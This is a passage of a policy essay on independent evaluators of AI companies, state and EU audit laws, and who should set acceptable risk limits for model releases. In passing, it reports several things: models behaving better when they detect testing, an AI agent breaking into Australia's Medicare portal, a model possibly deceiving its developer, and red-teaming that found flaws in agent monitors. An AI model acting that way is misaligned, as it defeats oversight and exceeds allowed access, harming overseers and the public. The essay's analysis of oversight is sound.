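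An AI company can also afford to buy an evaluator. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but organisations of this size rarely get such offers, and the next to get one might accept.

Six evaluators also can't read everything a large AI company produces. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the evaluators will spend most of their time keeping up. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and had to give much of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong,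 overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks to spot dangerous risks early, but admits that the comparison isn't perfect. Krell points out that a large bank gets teams of examiners with decades of practice. The difference in authority seems even more important. A bank can't choose its examiners or end their visit, and they work for an agency that can restrict the bank's business or close it.

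Even that authority helps only if someone uses it. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and a Federal Reserve review found that the supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix problems they already knew about. The regulator at Edenville was also too slow to enforce its spillway orders. An evaluator who reports a danger to an AI company has no such authority and has to rely on persuasion.

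### What evaluators can find out

Evaluators have already learned important things. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and expected Anthropic to revise the report in line with it. METR released its original and updated reviews and explained the differences between them. Anthropic apparently listened even though no one could force it to. But correcting a report costs far less than holding back a model, so this is only weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a finding that was more expensive to act on.

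The tests are also unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it's very hard to know whether a result is a good guide to how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse when many AI agents work together, as they did in July. Some models can also tell when somebody is testing them and may behave better as a result. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

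This is a good reason to let evaluators see training records and internal use as well as test results, because a model is less likely to be on its best behaviour while doing ordinary work. Mallen also thinks evaluations have produced fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to further some long-term goal. An evaluator's report can therefore be much better than a guess, although finding no sign of a problem doesn't prove that there isn't one.

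Embedded evaluators mainly narrow the gap between what a company knows and what one group of outsiders knows. The public still can't see most of the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators are to share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks instead. A water company reading METR's report has to trust METR much as it previously had to trust Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR has fewer reasons to mislead it, but the water company didn't choose METR and can't replace it.

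### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Suppose an evaluator estimates a one in 20,000 chance each year that attackers will use a new model to cut off a city's water. The members of the release board can all fully believe this estimate and still disagree about whether to release the model. The software firms would accept a chance of one in 1,000 and the banks one in 10,000, so both would release it. The water companies would accept only one in 100,000, so they would block it.

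Her estimate would settle the question only if it were above all three limits or below all three. Otherwise somebody has to choose whose limit to apply, and knowing more about the model doesn't help with that. If she can say only that the chance is between one in 5,000 and one in 50,000, better tests might help the banks decide, but they wouldn't change what the other two groups want.

For now the company makes this choice, although at OpenAI the foundation's safety committee can overrule it on a release. An evaluator can also make the choice without meaning to. If her report calls the risk "low", she has compared it with some limit, and most readers won't know which one. She would do better to give her estimate and its uncertainty, and let someone else judge whether the risk is low.

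The evaluators understand the models better than any legislator, and unlike the company's leaders they don't make money from a release, which is an argument for letting them set the limit themselves. John Stuart Mill wanted this kind of body for India, and the same objection applies here, that the people who would lose their water have no say in choosing the evaluators. Many evaluators also chose this work because they fear a catastrophe, so they may care less than most people do about the harm a delay does, for example to a patient waiting for a new drug. And a company would probably be less open with an evaluator who could block its next model.

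METR said in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its role has grown since then, but it has no more power over the companies' decisions than before.

Somebody also has to decide which risks evaluators should look for. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Weedon (2025) raises this issue about a contest in which OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding flaws in two of its models. The contest asked for previously unreported flaws and gave less attention to familiar harms, such as misinformation or people becoming too attached to a chatbot. An expert who knows how to find a flaw may not know whether the public would rather she looked for a different one.

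Apollo's work at OpenAI has a similar limit. It will test whether models work against their developers' intentions. A model that was secretly loyal to the chief executive might pass, because it would be doing what a developer intended. People who worry more about the company's leaders than about its models would want a different test, but OpenAI has little reason to add one to the contract.

Evaluators can at least bring other people, such as legislators, into the decision by publishing what they find. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people in the field called for new regulation.

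## Audit laws and a government's power to block a release

METR works inside Anthropic under a contract that Anthropic could decide not to renew. A law can require a company to admit an auditor, and can give a public official the power to act on what the auditor finds. By the end of 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all had laws on the most capable AI models. All of these laws let officials obtain some information and impose penalties, but only the EU's lets them take a model off the market.

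### What the laws let officials do

The governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It goes further than California's and New York's laws by requiring a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its strictest rules apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and take in over $500 million a year. From 2028, these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor to check that they do.

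The act sensibly bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor can see everything she reasonably needs, although the company may make her read it on its premises and restrict her notes. But the company picks and pays her, and it can remove trade secrets and security details from her report before the state sees it.

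The auditor checks only whether the company obeyed the act and its own plan, and the company decides in that plan how much risk is too much. Suppose the plan accepts a yearly chance of one in 1,000 that attackers use a model to cut off a city's water. The company could release a model with that risk and pass its audit. It can also loosen the plan and publish its reasons within 30 days.

A company can be fined up to $1 million the first time it breaks the plan and up to $3 million after that. Even the larger fine is less than 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for any company the audit rule covers. From January 2027, a large developer must file a statement and pay a fee to operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement gives names, addresses and owners, so officials couldn't use it to keep out a dangerous model.

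New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill the legislature first passed also barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature dropped this ban when it rewrote the act to resemble SB 53, a 2025 California law. Neither law requires an audit.

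California passed two more laws in September 2026, both about auditors rather than developers. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text of the first, under which a state agency will set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and recognise auditors who meet them. Developers don't have to hire a recognised auditor. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the second, which sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029 only registered auditors may carry out audits that check compliance with state law, and the state can remove auditors who break its rules. Governor Gavin Newsom has since told the agency to publish the SB 813 criteria by May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

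An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The version that passed bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. Auditors therefore still have a reason to please a company that might later hire them, the same weakness that James Mill's short terms of office had.

The European Commission has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or send outside experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, five hundred times the maximum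 in Illinois. But companies don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, and a recall can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

| Law | See | Penalise | Block or withdraw a model because it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
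| Illinois SB 315 | The same, and a redacted audit report from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Information about auditors | Can strike off auditors | No |
| EU AI Act | Documents and the model itself | Up to 3 per cent of revenue or €15 million | Yes, within the EU |

### What California may do next

In September Newsom asked four experts how to strengthen California's laws. He had vetoed a bill two years earlier that contained some of the measures he now wanted them to consider, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out. He released their 85-page report on 18 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, its recommendations include:

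- Independent auditors must test AI models, and the state should license the auditors.
- The state should consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them.
- Officials should be able to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.
- Companies should report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- The state should be able to limit the use of AI to design more AI.

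The experts also want the state to write the basic safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). This would close the largest gap in the Illinois law, because a company could no longer pass an audit by writing itself easy standards. The report covers only catastrophic risk. It argues that auditors licensed for this work would make it easier to test for other harms later, but people who worry more about discrimination or their jobs would have to wait.

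None of this is law yet. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with the legislature on incident reports and "real shutdown authority". Legislators could start introducing bills on 7 December. Newsom called his plan a "template" for the whole country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into federal law. It has support from both parties, and Ted Lieu, one of its Democratic supporters, called for a committee vote in September, as Jefferson Public Radio reported in October. Unless Congress passes the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

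### Licensed auditors and the credit-rating agencies

California's plans resemble a design that Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published in 2023. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a similar one. It works roughly like this:

1. The government decides on the outcome it wants, such as a maximum chance of a disaster.
2. It licenses private bodies to test models and certify those that meet the standard.
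3. Developers choose one of these bodies and pay it. Hadfield and Clark would make them do so by law, while under Fathom's plan they volunteer and get some protection from lawsuits.
4. The government withdraws the licence of any body whose certified models fall short.

Private bodies can pay for expertise that a government agency would struggle to afford, and if they compete for customers, they have a reason to invent better tests. The design also has politicians choose the risk limit and experts do the measurement, and the release board would have to divide the work the same way. Fathom (2026) welcomed the Californian report and said it reflected many of Fathom's own recommendations. Hadfield was one of the four experts, so this is not quite an independent endorsement of the design.

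The fourth step works badly for rare disasters. Suppose the limit for each model is a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per year, and a careless auditor certifies models that are ten times as dangerous. If 20 of its models are in use each year for ten years, the auditor has an 82 per cent chance of a clean record, compared with 98 per cent for a careful auditor. The government would therefore learn very little from the outcomes it is supposed to enforce, and would have to inspect the auditors' methods or repeat some of their tests.

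The policy analyst Keller Scholl makes a different objection in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to rate their safety. If one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government recognition, much like the licences in this design. But a strict agency would have lost business at once, while the penalties for a lax one came years later and never threatened its survival. A government commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

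Scholl thinks AI auditors would behave the same way, doing the minimum the government required and competing on speed and price. Somebody buying a building wants strict fire rules because he might be inside during a fire. But many companies that buy AI would welcome a lenient auditor, since they would get a cheaper or more useful product and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. This is a strong point because it means customers can't be relied on to punish bad auditors. A commenter on his article adds that the rating agencies could at least have read every loan, while nobody can yet read most of what happens inside a model.

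Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that separate verification bodies would "insulate the facts" from politics. Even if he is right, the companies that hire these bodies could still influence their findings. Defenders of licensed auditors can answer this better by pointing to the rules on conflicts of interest. Under SB 813, the state can withdraw its recognition from an auditor whose independence is in doubt, and a clean audit doesn't settle a lawsuit in the company's favour. But a company that is barred from paying for a favourable result can still replace an auditor who reports problems.

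Assigning auditors to companies would remove much of the auditors' reason to be lenient, and there is good evidence that it can work. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested it on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Others got auditors at random, who received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that somebody might repeat their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited later polluted less.

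Scholl rejects random assignment because auditors would no longer compete, and competition was supposed to produce better tests. He is right that something would be lost, but if he is also right that auditors would compete to be quick and lenient, most of that competition isn't worth keeping. The state could reward better tests without letting the company choose its auditor by giving more work to auditors who find faults that others miss. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The Gujarat results may not apply fully to AI audits, since a second inspector can measure a chimney again much more easily than she can repeat a judgement about whether a model is hiding something.

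A legal duty can also change how companies treat auditors. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. This may well happen at a company like Anthropic, which has sometimes given evaluators more than any law required, but it matters less at a company that would otherwise admit no auditors.

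### Amodei's proposal for a power to block

An auditor who finds a dangerous model still needs someone with the power to stop it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed that the United States regulate AI somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test models above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model if the tests showed an unacceptable risk of any of these. Either a public agency or government-licensed private bodies could do the testing, so the proposal is compatible with Hadfield and Clark's design. The difference is that a public authority would make the final decision, rather than the auditor or the company's customers.

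The June proposal covers only model releases, so it would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's November proposal also covered training.

His comparison with aircraft also supports his critics. The FAA let Boeing's own employees approve much of the design of the 737 MAX, partly because it didn't have enough engineers. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would find it even harder to hire people who understand the models, because the companies pay far more. It might end up relying on the companies for its judgements as well as its facts. SB 813 requires the state to include engineers from competing AI companies in the groups that advise on standards. The state needs their knowledge, but they could easily agree on standards that suit all their employers.

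Rules can also protect large companies from competition by small ones. A $5 million audit is a minor expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but a company with $50 million may have to close. Anthropic has promised substantial money to promote Amodei's plan, so it is fair to ask whether the company would gain from it. The Illinois law reduces the burden on small companies by requiring audits only of developers with revenue above $500 million. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, and Amodei's threshold, which is based on computing power, would cover that model when the Illinois threshold would not. Public money for small companies' tests would reduce their burden without exempting them.

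A more serious difficulty is that audits are slow. Illinois's audits begin a year and a half after its governor signed the act, and a yearly audit may reach a model long after a newer one has replaced it. Amodei himself warns about rigid lists of requirements. He says Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy suggests that rules that turn out to matter very little could take up 95 per cent of the effort, while the list omits some of the largest risks. This is a good argument for putting the four risks in the law and letting an agency update the tests. But an agency that can rewrite its tests quickly can also more easily rewrite them unfairly.

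An agency would also block some releases that it should have allowed. Amodei's answer is to limit its blocking power to four risks, so that it couldn't block a model just for giving bad medical advice. This limit doesn't help when people disagree about how large one of those four risks is.

### The case for voluntary measures

President Donald Trump's administration prefers voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord. Trump's main reason is competition with China, and he has described calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", according to Jefferson Public Radio. If American companies have to wait while Chinese ones don't, a water company may face attacks that use an equally dangerous Chinese model, which no American official could have blocked.

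The strength of this argument depends on how long a review takes. Chinese models are about seven months behind, so a review of a month or two would use up part of the lead, while a year-long review would outlast it. The argument also applies more to a ban on training than to a ban on release, because a company that has to hold a model back can still use it to build the next one. That internal use would still worry people who fear what companies do with unreleased models.

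The administration also objects to separate state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump complained that fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The complaint is reasonable, but so far the states have mostly copied one another. New York, for example, rewrote its act to match California's. Illinois will let a developer follow a federal law instead of its own if the federal law is at least about as strict and also requires audits. The best way to avoid fifty sets of rules would be for Congress to pass such a law.

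### When the government is the danger

A government that can block an AI model can use that power against its critics. In 1972 President Richard Nixon said privately that the *Washington Post* would have trouble renewing its television licences, and some of his associates later challenged the licences of its Florida stations. The *Post* kept them, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, wrote that defending them had cost more than a million dollars. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had to go to court. The government would have had a much more effective threat if it could have blocked the company's next model.

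The government could also block a model for everyone else and use it itself. The Illinois law wouldn't prevent this, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Amodei acknowledges the danger. He mentions the East India Company as a company that took on some of the qualities of a state, and he doesn't think governments or companies can safely have complete control of AI. He suggests that anyone facing government action should have a right to AI as capable as whatever the government uses in that action. This right would be of some use to a person fighting a legal case, but it would do very little to protect a crowd from a drone.

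A narrow law helps prevent abuse because it gives the government fewer excuses to block a release. Under a law limited to dangers such as biological weapons, an official who wants to punish a company for its politics has to claim that its model could help make one, and outside testers can contradict him in public. This works only if the testers can publish without permission from either the government or the company.

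Courts can then overturn an order that the evidence doesn't support. But judges often defer to an agency on technical questions, and the delay might ruin a company before it wins its case. Courts can also weaken a good order, as the appeals court did at Edenville when it allowed the turbines to run again. A fair rule might let a block take effect at once but expire after a few weeks unless the agency persuades a judge to extend it.

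Dividing the power among several agencies is close to what Madison wanted, and the result depends a great deal on whether one agency can block a model or all of them have to agree. Take the invented check that caught 75 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly stopped 5 per cent of safe ones. If two such agencies make their mistakes independently:

| | Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly stopped | Gain per model, $ billion |
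|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 75% | 5% | +0.30 |
| Two, either can block | 94% | 10% | +0.16 |
| Two, both have to agree | 56% | 0.25% | +0.24 |

With these figures, requiring both agencies to agree costs $0.06 billion more per model than using a single agency. That is a fairly low price for making it harder for a president to punish one company, provided he can't dismiss the heads of both agencies. It also makes it easier for a company to escape, since it needs to capture only one agency.

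Legislatures can also make the power expire unless they renew it, as Parliament did with the East India Company's powers. An AI agency's power could come up for review every two or three years. But if the legislature couldn't agree on a renewal, the check would disappear, which the companies might prefer. And if the president's party controls the legislature and doesn't mind abuse of the power, a review will achieve little.

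### People who can't vote for the government

Every government in these examples answers to its own voters. About one in 200 of the world's people live in California, and about one in 25 live in the United States. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare portal, Australians could not vote for anybody with power over the company.

A government that perfectly represented its own people could still approve a model that does more harm than good. In the earlier example, a model produced $6 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm. Suppose Americans get half the benefits, because the companies and most of their shareholders are American, and suffer a fifth of the harm. They gain $3 billion and lose $2 billion, so their government, like the developer it is supposed to check, has a reason to want the model released, even though the world as a whole loses $4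 billion.

Even unselfish American officials may overlook people abroad, because they may never hear from them. Under Illinois's reporting rule, for example, a developer has to tell the state about a critical incident within 72 hours but has no general duty to tell the victim. It may not have to tell anyone about an incident that doesn't put lives at risk in some way. The law counts an incident as critical if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify under the last condition, but the Medicare breach probably would not qualify at all.

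Foreign governments also have some influence. Nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, thinks medium-sized countries and California could use their combined economic weight to make companies follow such guidelines. This could work while those countries are important customers. But they can threaten only to stop buying, which would not prevent a model bought by someone else from getting into their hospitals' computers.

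Most of the people who died in the two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, had no vote in the United States, whose regulator, the FAA, had approved the plane. China and the EU were able to protect their own airspace by grounding it before the FAA did. International rules also let the country where a plane crashes lead the investigation, and let countries whose citizens died send an expert. A similar rule for AI would have let Australia run the inquiry into the Medicare breach and see OpenAI's records for itself. Companies would object to showing their secrets to many governments, but a right to investigate one incident is much narrower than a right to examine everything.

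Such a rule would let people abroad find out what went wrong. To influence a decision beforehand, they would need a role in setting the limit, perhaps through a treaty or seats on the body that writes the standards. Somebody would then have to decide how many seats each country gets. Allocating seats by population would favour India and China, allocating them by money would favour the United States, and one seat per country would give Iceland as much say as Indonesia.

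### What a poll can justify

In a Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced AI models. Jefferson Public Radio's description of the question mentions no trade-offs, and people often agree to a safety measure when nobody tells them what they would give up for it.

A Gallup survey from the spring of 2025 is more informative because it included a trade-off. Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. But Gallup didn't ask how much delay respondents would accept, and the question combined safety with data security, so some of them may have been thinking mainly of their privacy.

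These are large majorities on a choice between two options, where a majority cycle can't arise. They are good evidence that the public wants rules, and they give a legislature a good reason to pass a testing law. But a poll can't show that a particular test works, and a majority in favour of testing doesn't necessarily favour letting officials block a model, since someone could want tests only so that buyers know what they are getting.

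Pollsters could directly ask people for the highest yearly chance of a city losing its water that they would accept in return for a given benefit. The median answer could then serve as the limit, as it could on the release board. But most people have little feeling for the difference between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and their answers could change a lot with the wording. A panel that spent a few days hearing from the software firms, the banks and the water companies would probably give steadier answers than a telephone poll. If the panel included only Californians, it would still leave out nearly everybody the model could harm.
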